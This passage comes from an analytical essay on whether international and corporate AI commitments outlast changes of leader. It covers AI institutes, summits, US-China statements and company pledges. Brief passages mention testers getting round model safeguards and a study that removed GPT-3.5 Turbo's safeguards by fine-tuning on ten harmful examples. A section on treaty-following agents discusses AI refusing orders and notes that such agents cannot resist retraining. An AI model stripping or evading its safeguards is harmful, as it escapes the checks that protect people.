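National agencies are a closer comparison for AI institutes, and they seem to end more often. The political scientist David Lewis found that 62% of the US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. If new agencies had appeared at an even pace, the average one would have had about 25 years in which to end, which implies that nearly 4% of surviving agencies ended each year. At that rate, about 73 of every 100 agencies would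 survive eight years, compared with about 91 at a rate of 1.2%.

Lewis's result on turnover is compatible with Debre and Dijkstra's finding that domestic politics did not matter. A single government controls a national agency, so one election can bring in people who want to close it. Closing an international organisation usually takes many governments, which rarely change at the same time.

### Britain's institute under three prime ministers

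Britain's institute began with a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced it that November at the Bletchley Park summit. It has since continued through a change of governing party, when Keir Starmer replaced Sunak in 2024, and a change of Labour leader, when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026.

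Starmer's government kept the institute and in February 2025 changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The testing programme fitted this narrower purpose and continued.

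Burnham's arrival looked less promising for the institute. Before the handover, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing in the week he took office, expected him to have trouble balancing domestic priorities with a tense international situation. Yet three months later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, over an unstated period.

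By then, staff who had served earlier leaders held senior posts. Jade Leung had been Starmer's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her promotion in September. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, was one of the two directors who sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* in November. Their influence on the new prime minister is hard to judge because alarming AI incidents during 2026 gave any government a reason to spend more.

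The institute is a directorate of a government department and has no power to stop a release. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one member complained that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, and that the company had released them anyway. The member wanted a law allowing the institute to delay or block launches. A minister confirmed only that the institute had tested both models before their release.

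Its access to models is also less secure than its budget. In early September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US officials had reviewed them, Reuters reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

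Britain regained access in October after lobbying Washington. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain had lost access even though it had not dropped the commitment and the leadership in Washington had not changed. Money and staff kept the institute open but could not guarantee it access to the newest models.

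### America's institute under three names

Joe Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards. The institute's 2024 strategy covered risks to individual rights, public safety and national security. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. The institute continued to operate after Biden's 2023 AI order was revoked, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

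In autumn 2026 it received a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order of September 29 had promoted the term "super intelligence", and agencies began to revise their wording. NASA, for example, updated its page that November (*What is Super Intelligence?*, Friesen, 2024).

The current mandate keeps part of the work of Biden's institute. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and tests for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons among the centre's tasks. But the centre must also evaluate rivals' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Biden's institute had worked with those governments to build common safety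 practices.

The company agreements have lasted better than one might expect. In May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The earlier partnerships continued, but on renegotiated terms that reflected Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the agreements allow government tests before release, further assessments afterwards, and joint research.

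Companies had reasons to continue whoever was president. Government tests can warn them early of a dangerous flaw and give them some political protection. Because the agreements are voluntary, companies can leave if the tests become a burden. That makes the agreements easy to keep but limits what they can force a company to do.

The leadership of America's AI safety agency has been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

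ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials there could soften the findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring more money.

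Some outside users objected. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and OpenAI called for more money and support for the centre, but the reports had still not resumed by early November. The centre still does technical work. On November 24 it asked for public comment on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, published as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

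| Part | British institute by late 2026 | American institute by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Changed once | Changed twice |
| Mandate | Narrowed to security risks | Narrowed to security risks, with new duties to assess rivals and resist foreign rules |
| Leadership | Advisers to two earlier prime ministers in senior posts | No permanent director |
| Money | Additional £120 million | $10 million a year |
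| Company testing | Continues after a gap in September | Continues on renegotiated terms, with three more companies |
| Publication | Continues | Reports on model safety stopped; draft guidance continues |

Both countries still test models for severe dangers. In the United States, the commitment to tell the public what the tests found is not being kept, at least for now. The US office that once did wider work on individual rights still exists, but little of that work remains.

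These two cases are too few to show that larger budgets protect institutes. Political support also differed, since British ministers of both parties wanted their institute while many of Trump's allies distrusted the "safety" label. Britain's second succession was an easier test because Labour stayed in power.

### The network of institutes

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their AI safety institutes in a network. The United States chaired the network, which had ten members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It first met in San Francisco that November, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election.

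The network survived the American change of government, but with a different name and leader. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety institutes" from the title. Britain became its coordinator. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that at the next meeting, planned for July, Britain would publish best practices for evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

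The new title describes shared measurement, which governments can support without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or what to do about it. This probably helped keep the United States in the network. But members now promise each other less, so the network's survival is weaker evidence that the original commitment to work together on safety has lasted. Kendall presented Britain's future partners as "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. If the network comes to depend on them, it could survive an American exit, but it would lose the government with the most influence over the companies that build the leading models.

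### Inspections that expose a breach early

Inspections make secret cheating less profitable by shortening the time before a partner notices and responds. The repeated game described earlier can show by how much. The payoffs stay the same, except that a cheat now collects the prize every year until the partner notices. If that takes d years, a leader whose weight on next year is w keeps the agreement when

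w^d ≥ (prize − 3) / (prize − 1)

With d equal to one, this is the earlier formula. Longer delays raise the patience that a leader needs.

| Time until the partner notices | Weight needed, prize of 5 | Weight needed, prize of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 years | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 years | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The leader with a 75% chance of staying in office had a weight of 0.675. That leader cheats even for the smaller prize if a breach takes two years to discover, but keeps the agreement even for the larger prize if inspectors would find a breach within six months. Good inspections can thus make up for some of a successor's impatience, or for their belief that cheating would bring large gains.

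Organisations, inspections and software do little to stop a leader from openly withdrawing from a commitment. UN nuclear inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal, but Trump withdrew the United States from it anyway.

Inspections can also end before the commitment they protect. Inspections under the INF Treaty stopped in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, as its terms provided. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, inspectors had no right to investigate on site. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but the two governments paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them.

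Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement would look mainly at computing chips, since training a leading model takes very large numbers of them. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a compact fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would take a sample of chips, read the fingerprints, and ask the owner for training records that match. An owner who had secretly trained a banned model would have to forge records that matched the fingerprints.

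A small random sample of chips can be enough to detect a secret training run. Suppose a country has ten million registered AI chips and secretly uses 100,000 of them, or 1%, for a banned run. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random, the chance that at least one comes from the secret run is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This assumes that the register is complete and that nobody has tampered with the chips. Inspectors would never sample a chip that a government had kept off the register, so they would also need to track chips from the factories that make them.

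A successor could still expel the inspectors or order the chips' owners to disable the checks, but partners would notice within weeks and could respond before the government had finished a long training run. The White House Accord has no comparable arrangement so far, and by early November 2026 the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

### AI agents that follow a treaty

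A more speculative proposal would build the commitment into the software that carries out a government's work. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, starts from the expectation that states will hand many tasks to AI agents, systems that can pursue a goal over many steps without detailed instructions. A treaty-following agent would obey its government but refuse any instruction that would breach a designated treaty. The article calls a treaty written for this purpose an AI-guiding treaty.

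The method extends AI companies' existing practice of training models to follow a written set of principles. It would also address a problem with inspections. To check how a rival uses its military or intelligence AI agents, a government might have to see secret instructions, which the rival would never allow. If the agents reliably refused forbidden tasks, the two sides might need to verify only how each had built and configured its agents.

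Suppose two states agree not to attack each other's power grids through computer networks, and a new defence minister on one side orders an attack. Human officers might object, but the minister could replace them with more willing ones. An AI agent designed to follow the treaty would refuse the order no matter who gave it. The minister would have to withdraw from the treaty, change the agents or have somebody else do the work, any of which would take time and involve more people who might reveal the plan. The more work the government had given these agents, the more disruptive changing them would be.

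The law would also need to establish who is responsible for what the agents do. The article favours treating their actions as the state's own under the existing rules on state responsibility, so a government could not blame a breach on its software. It also considers two ways to settle what a treaty means: agents could apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules of interpretation, or the parties could write special rules and set up a tribunal. The choice matters because a new government that could instruct its own agents on the treaty's meaning could loosen the commitment without leaving the treaty or replacing anything.

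The proposal's main weakness is that the government bound by the agents also controls them. An agent trained to refuse a forbidden order cannot refuse to be retrained or switched off, and people concerned about AI safety would not want it to. A successor could replace the agent with a model that lacks the restriction, or give the work to a private contractor. The article leaves contractors' agents for later study.

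Retraining may also be cheap. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents by training it further on ten harmful examples. Developers may have made later models harder to alter, but a government with full access to its own system would have much more freedom to change it than those researchers had.

Replacing agents throughout an army or a ministry would take longer than altering one model, so the design could still delay a successor. The delay would warn the treaty partner only if it knew which version each agent was running, for example through chips that run only approved versions and record any change. Few governments would let a rival check their military software so closely. Without such a check, the partner might not learn that a new leader had replaced the agents until the new ones attacked.

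## AI commitments between governments after a change of leader

Only one of the main international commitments on AI since 2023 is a binding treaty. Some of the others have no agreed text, only what each government said after a meeting. The table gives the status of each in early December 2026.

| Commitment | Form | Who agreed to it | Signers still in office | In text | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
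| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Nonbinding declaration | 28 countries and the EU | About 16 of 28 national leaders, and the EU's | Stands | Summits and a scientific report continue, but the summits have changed subject |
| Seoul statements, May 2024 | Nonbinding declaration by leaders, with a separate ministers' statement | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | 4 of 10 national leaders, and the EU's | Stand | The network of institutes continues under a new name; governments have not agreed on risk thresholds |
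| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Treaty | The United States, Britain, the EU and others | Biden and Starmer have gone; the EU's Ursula von der Leyen remains | Stands | Little or none in the United States, which signed but has not ratified |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Matching accounts of a meeting | Biden and Xi | Xi | Neither side has withdrawn it | Overlaps with existing US policy |
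| Trump–Xi AI safety channel, September 2026 | Announcements by both governments | Trump and Xi | Both | Stands | Too early to judge |
| Trump–Xi statement on military AI, November 2026 | Spoken understanding | Trump and Xi | Both | No agreed text published | Unclear |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nonbinding declaration | Six countries and ten companies | Emmanuel Macron and the other signers of a month ago | Stands | Too early to judge |

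The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the newest of these commitments. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), its signers promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China did not sign.

### Counting the Bletchley leaders

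No one signed the Bletchley Declaration. The British government listed the 28 countries represented at the summit, along with the European Union, and many of those countries had sent ministers. One can count the remaining leaders by checking whether the person who led each national government on November 1, 2023 leads it now. Where a president holds the main executive power, as in France, the president counts as the leader. Switzerland, whose presidency rotates every year among seven ministers, counts as changed because Alain Berset, its president in 2023, has left the government.

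By this method, 12 of the 28 countries have a new leader: Canada, Chile, Germany, Indonesia, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other 16 are Australia, Brazil, China, France, India, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Israel is the least certain entry because it had to hold an election by the end of October 2026, and coalition talks there can take months. If a new prime minister has taken office there, 13 countries have a new leader and 15 do not.

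A stricter count would include only the formal head of government, who in France, Rwanda and Ukraine is the prime minister. All three countries have changed prime minister since 2023, so that count would be 13.

Sixteen of the 28 Bletchley leaders (57%) were still in office after 3.1 years, so about 16.5% of those remaining left each year. At that rate, half of the 28 would have left office by about September 2027. In Nyarko's data, about 1.2% of US international agreements ended each year. Leaders leave more than ten times as fast as ordinary agreements end, so an agreement that lasted only as long as its signers would be unusually short-lived.

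The count understates the change because it gives every country the same weight. Of the G7 leaders of 2023, only Macron and Italy's Giorgia Meloni remain. The American succession mattered most, because US companies build most of the leading models. The same party stayed in power in Canada and Singapore, while a different party took over in the United States, Britain, Germany, South Korea and Chile.

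### How the summits changed their subject

At Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, governments discussed severe harm from the most advanced models and backed a scientific report on the risks, whose second full edition came out in February 2026. At Seoul, six months after Bletchley, leaders gave innovation and inclusivity the same prominence as safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to develop proposals, before the next summit in France, for thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. The Paris summit of February 2025 did not adopt any thresholds.

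Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, writes that France's AI Action Summit concentrated on economic opportunity and ended with investment pledges worth more than $100 billion. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. Trump had been in office for three weeks, and Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his Paris speech and argued that restrictions would paralyse a promising technology. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. Because Keir Starmer's government was asking for more about security, its refusal is weak evidence that he had dropped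 the commitment Rishi Sunak made at Bletchley. The American refusal is stronger evidence of a change of policy.

The series continued with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, this time including the United States, endorsed a declaration that dealt mainly with access to AI and economic growth. The summits have survived changes of leader in Britain, South Korea and the United States, but a government can now take part without promising anything about severe risks.

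The G7's focus shifted in a similar way. In 2023 its members agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers that covered matters such as testing models for biological threats. Their leaders' 2025 statement on AI and prosperity did not contain the word "safety", according to Kraus. Five of the seven leaders had changed in between, so succession is an obvious explanation.

France's reversal on AI regulation is a good reason to doubt that changes of leader explain every shift in policy. In late 2023, eighteen months after proposing that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose models, the French government joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. Macron was president throughout, and the reversal came a year before Trump's election, so neither a new French president nor Trump's win could have caused it. Kraus connects it to the rise of Mistral, a French AI company whose co-founder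 Cédric O, a former minister under Macron, warned that the Act could kill the firm. Kraus also points to competition with China, industry lobbying and the growing commercial success of AI, all of which would have put pressure on the previous leaders too.

Several of Biden's other initiatives lost momentum after he left. His administration had led the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which all 193 members supported, and had promoted a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Nobody formally cancelled either. But in February 2026, at a military AI conference in A Coruña, Spain, the United States joined China in declining to endorse a nonbinding declaration that about a third of the countries present accepted. The Biden administration had endorsed the corresponding text in 2024.

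### The one binding text

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, which had sought exemptions for private companies, was among the first to sign. The final text gives each party some choice about how to deal with those companies. The convention takes effect after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council members.

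A leader who inherits a signed but unratified treaty has only a light duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Bill Clinton signed the treaty creating the International Criminal Court on December 31, 2000, three weeks before he left office. In May 2002 the Bush administration ended the duty by sending the United Nations a short letter. Trump could do the same with the AI convention, but leaving it unratified has almost the same result and attracts less attention. Starmer's government signed for Britain, so Andy Burnham has inherited the decision on whether to ratify.

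### Human control under two presidents

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, about nine weeks before Donald Trump succeeded Biden. Their governments had held official talks on AI in Geneva that May. The White House reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese government's account included the same point. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) calls this a signed agreement, but the two governments published only their own accounts of the meeting.

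Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The meeting planned for September would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). If so, the two governments had gone more than two years without one.

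After Xi visited Washington in late September, the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the administration's preferred term for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. In a fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House promised that the "next exchange" would take place by November, which implies that the two sides had already held one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments announced the incident channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

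By October 2, about a week after the summit, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). At about the same time, he announced the White House Accord with American companies. Earlier in September, he had told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

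These remarks threaten the dialogue more than the incident channel. Officials are unlikely to discuss AI risks frankly with a rival if they think the president does not want them to. An emergency channel requires much less, and hostile governments have kept such channels open for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963. John F. Kennedy was killed five months later and Nikita Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, but their successors used the line during the Six-Day War of 1967. Operators on both sides tested it constantly, so it kept working without new leaders having to think about it.

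China has suspended talks with the United States even when neither country had changed its leader. It cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after the US House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore them only when Biden and Xi met in November 2023. A dispute over Taiwan or computer chips could interrupt the two countries' AI channel well before either changes its leader.

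### From Lima to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. His remarks appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

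The Chinese government's account is different. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua did not mention military decisions or report that Trump had agreed.

| | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Trump and Xi, 2026 |
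|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Using nuclear weapons | Any military decision by AI, or only major operations |
| Human role | Control | Involvement |
| Public confirmation | Both governments, in matching terms | A US cabinet member; China mentioned only human control of AI in general |
| Definitions and checks | None | None |

The 2026 understanding covers more decisions but requires less of the humans. If an AI system chooses 200 targets overnight and an officer approves the whole list in a minute, the officer is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. A nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation, so a fully automatic launch would breach both promises. If a person merely confirmed a machine's recommendation to launch, that could satisfy the 2026 promise and still arguably breach the 2024 one.

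Neither version covers the information given to the person deciding. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An AI system that produced a more convincing false warning could lead to a nuclear strike even if a human kept full control of the order.

It is also unclear what either government would have to change to keep the new promise. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the promise will work. Trump said in an interview that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology. Euronews'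 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches.

### Survival, renewal or coincidence

The 2024 Lima promise may not have survived the change of president, since the talks lapsed and Bessent presented the Shenzhen understanding as an achievement of Trump's trip without mentioning Biden's. But neither government withdrew the promise, and no public evidence suggests that either has handed the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine.

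That restraint does not prove much about the promise, because American conduct would probably have been the same without the Lima meeting. The Pentagon had already committed in its 2022 nuclear strategy to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions about nuclear use, and in December 2024 Congress added a similar principle to the annual defence law. The statement may still have given each side useful information about the other's intentions.

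The second president could also have arrived at similar words without borrowing from the first. Xi's demand for human control is older than both meetings. China used nearly the same words in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he launched in October 2023, and he repeated them in Washington in September 2026. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account of those talks, Xi proposed continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI. Few leaders want a machine to start a war for them, and a series of alarming AI incidents in 2026 had made the subject hard to avoid.

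Renewal best describes what happened, although the evidence is thin. Xi took part in both meetings, so one party to the later promise had also made the earlier one. The governments also repeated the same steps: an agreement to talk, then official talks, then a statement about human control at an Asia-Pacific summit. The older promise had stopped producing visible activity by the time a new president made another on a related subject. If American or Chinese officials later cite the Lima wording, or include it in the action plan that the two leaders agreed to draw up in Shenzhen, the case that the earlier promise survived will be stronger.

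One promise reappearing is weak evidence that others will. The Biden administration started at least half a dozen international efforts on AI, and this is the one that the same two governments most clearly repeated. It was also among the easiest to repeat, since military commanders have their own reasons to want control over their weapons.

### A fixed term and an open one

Trump is in his final term, and his party had just lost the midterm elections when he travelled to Shenzhen (The National, *Trump begins China visit marked by high-stakes talks on war and trade*, 2026). Xi faces no term limit. He has led the Communist Party since 2012 and has dealt with Obama, Trump, Biden and Trump again.

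This gives the two leaders different reasons to be cautious. Chinese negotiators know that an informal American promise may last only two more years, so they have little reason to make permanent concessions. The Americans can expect Xi to be in office next year, but they have no evidence of how his successor would treat his promises. Xi made every Chinese commitment in the table, so the Lima case shows the effect of a change of leader only on the American side.

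The nearest precedent for a Chinese succession is the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. Of the leaders behind it, Richard Nixon resigned in 1974, and Zhou Enlai and Mao Zedong died in 1976. Their successors kept it and added joint communiqués in 1979 and 1982. Both countries still wanted help against the Soviet Union, which probably mattered more than the Shanghai Communiqué's wording. The equivalent today would be a fear of uncontrolled AI shared by Xi's successor and the next American president.

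A new Chinese leader might also not have all of Xi's powers. The party leadership and the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, do not always change hands together. Hu Jintao became party leader in November 2002, but Jiang Zemin kept the military post until September 2004. During such an overlap, it would be unclear who had the final say on military AI, and the leader meeting foreign governments might be unable to speak for the armed forces.

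Xi is 73 and has named no successor. If, purely for illustration, he had a 5% chance of leaving office each year, the chance of a Chinese succession would be about 10% by January 2029 and about 27% by January 2033. At least one American succession is certain by either date, so in the short run change is more likely to come from the American side.

Other disputes could end the cooperation before either man leaves. The United States tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) were less confident, and saw the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the truce.

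### The next tests

The first opportunity to put the military promise in writing comes in mid-December 2026, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. Even a short joint text would give a later president something specific to keep or reject. At present, a successor could accurately say that no agreed wording exists.

France chooses a new president in April 2027, and Macron cannot run for a third consecutive term. He is the only national leader to have backed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, hosted the Paris summit and launched the Paris Call. His departure would leave at most 15 of the leaders who backed the Bletchley declaration in office. The Paris Call will then be about six months old, no treaty will back it, and its signers will have had little time to make incident alerts routine. A useful test is whether the new French government sends or receives an alert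 in its first year.

China's Communist Party is due to choose its leadership for the next five years at its congress in the autumn of 2027. If it keeps Xi, it will take longer to find out whether China's AI commitments outlast him. Promoting an obvious successor would let other governments ask that person's views on those commitments.

The US commitment will be tested when a new president takes office in January 2029. A Republican successor would not guarantee continuity, because Vance's criticism in Paris came from inside the administration that later set up the channel. A Democrat might find it easier to keep a promise that resembles Biden's. Under either, a first year without talks would be weak evidence that the channel had ended, since Trump's second administration took about 16 months to agree to a dialogue with China. A similar delay would last until May 2030. The two governments would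 know much sooner whether officials still answer the incident line, but they may not tell anyone else.

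## Company pledges and agreements between rivals after a change of chief executive

Chief executives leave office almost as often as heads of government. *Smokescreen* (Artiga González, Schmid and Yermack, 2013) compared US price-fixing companies with similar ones, and about 10.5% of the companies changed chief executive in a given year. The figure was about 15% in the larger sample of listed US companies in *CEO Overconfidence and Collusion* (Giebel, Marvão and colleagues, 2026). The national leaders represented at Bletchley left office at a rate of about 16.5% a year. At the company rates, a chief executive has a 19% to 33% chance of staying in charge throughout a ten-year pledge.

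Companies have been making and breaking public pledges for decades, mostly on the environment, so there is more evidence about them than about AI.

### Why a successor might drop a pledge

A board that dismisses a chief executive, or hires one from outside, has often decided that the strategy must change. Investors then expect the new chief executive to review the strategy in the first months. A new chief executive can present dropping a pledge as a fresh start, while the person who made it would appear to be admitting failure.

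Accounting gives new chief executives a similar reason to act early. Suppose a company values a plant at $10 billion and writes off $1 billion a year over the plant's remaining ten years. A new chief executive who cuts the plant's value to $6 billion takes a $4 billion loss at once, which people blame on the predecessor. The yearly charge then falls to $600 million, so reported profit rises by $400 million a year although the business is no better. Accountants call this a "big bath". A new chief executive can likewise write off the money and reputation that a predecessor invested in a pledge, treating the pledge as another old mistake.

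The public may also associate a pledge with the person who announced it, so a successor gets little credit for keeping it and contradicts only a predecessor's words by dropping it.

New chief executives may also have reasons to keep pledges. Liu (2020), in *Impression management against early dismissal?*, argues that they have a reason to improve their company's social record, because a good impression helps to protect them from early dismissal. According to Boston College's *Successor CEOs bring more change with predecessors out of the picture* (2013), successors make more changes once the predecessor has left completely. A founder who stays on as chair may therefore protect a pledge for a while.

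### Average effects are small

*Is Corporate Social Responsibility an Agency Problem?* (2015) tested whether a company's social and environmental record depends on its chief executive or its owners. It covered 1,111 listed US companies and 599 forced departures of chief executives between 1996 and 2005. It measured each company's record using ratings from the research firm KLD, which counted strengths and weaknesses on matters such as the environment, employees and human rights. The ratings did not change significantly after a new chief executive arrived, even after allowing for earlier financial performance.

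Forced departures are a good test because they are when a board is most likely to want a change. The same study found that boards of companies with positive ratings were quicker to dismiss a chief executive over poor returns. A 10% fall in the share price over a quarter raised the likelihood of dismissal by 1.94% at these companies, compared with 1.1% at companies whose strengths and weaknesses balanced. This suggests that attentive owners wanted the social programmes and still wanted them after the chief executive had gone.

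*Steering sustainability* (2025), a university thesis, reached a similar result using 5,390 yearly company records from 2003 to 2023. It compared each company with itself over time and found no systematic change in environmental and social ratings after a new chief executive took over.

Other results vary with the country and the kind of successor. Heavily polluting Chinese companies tended to neglect environmental goals after hiring a chief executive from outside, while listed European companies tended to improve their ratings after a succession. *A double-edged sword*, which covered private Chinese listed companies from 2010 to 2019, found that interim chief executives did fewer good works and engaged in less misconduct.

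Poor social performance can also lead to a change of chief executive. According to Exel Magazine, Dai and colleagues found that companies replaced their chief executives faster when social performance fell. A company's bad record under a new chief executive may therefore have begun under the previous one.

Ratings are an imprecise way to judge whether a company keeps its promises, because it could abandon its one expensive pledge, keep dozens of cheap programmes and hardly change its score. An average change of zero could also hide some successors who cut programmes and others who expanded them. Still, the studies rule out a general collapse of social programmes when the leader changes.

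### Targets that disappear

Lu (2025), in *Nature Climate Change*, studied specific promises rather than ratings, following 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) missed their targets and 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared.

Finnair's target is one of those that disappeared. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when 2020 arrived, the airline's financial statements did not mention it. Finnair had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

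Estimates of how often companies keep their pledges depend heavily on how the vanished targets are counted. Leaving them out gives a success rate of 88% (633 of 721), while counting them all as failures gives 61%. The true figure is probably closer to 61%, since a company that had met its target would usually have wanted to say so.

The press covered only three of the 88 failures. Lu found no significant reaction in share prices and no change in the tone of media coverage or in environmental scores after a company failed. NewClimate Institute, a climate research group, argues that the present system rewards companies for setting ambitious targets and barely checks whether they meet them.

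If missing a target has so few consequences, a company has less need to use a change of leader as an excuse. The chief executive who signed a pledge can also abandon it, and Lu's totals do not show how many of the companies had changed chief executive. Pledges with no due date, including many on AI, are even easier to forget because there is no set year when anyone would ask about them.

Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) offers more hopeful evidence. The number of net zero targets kept growing in 2025 despite a political backlash, and rollbacks were still the exception. But most of those targets are due decades from now, so few companies have had to spend much to keep them yet.

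### BP before and after Bernard Looney

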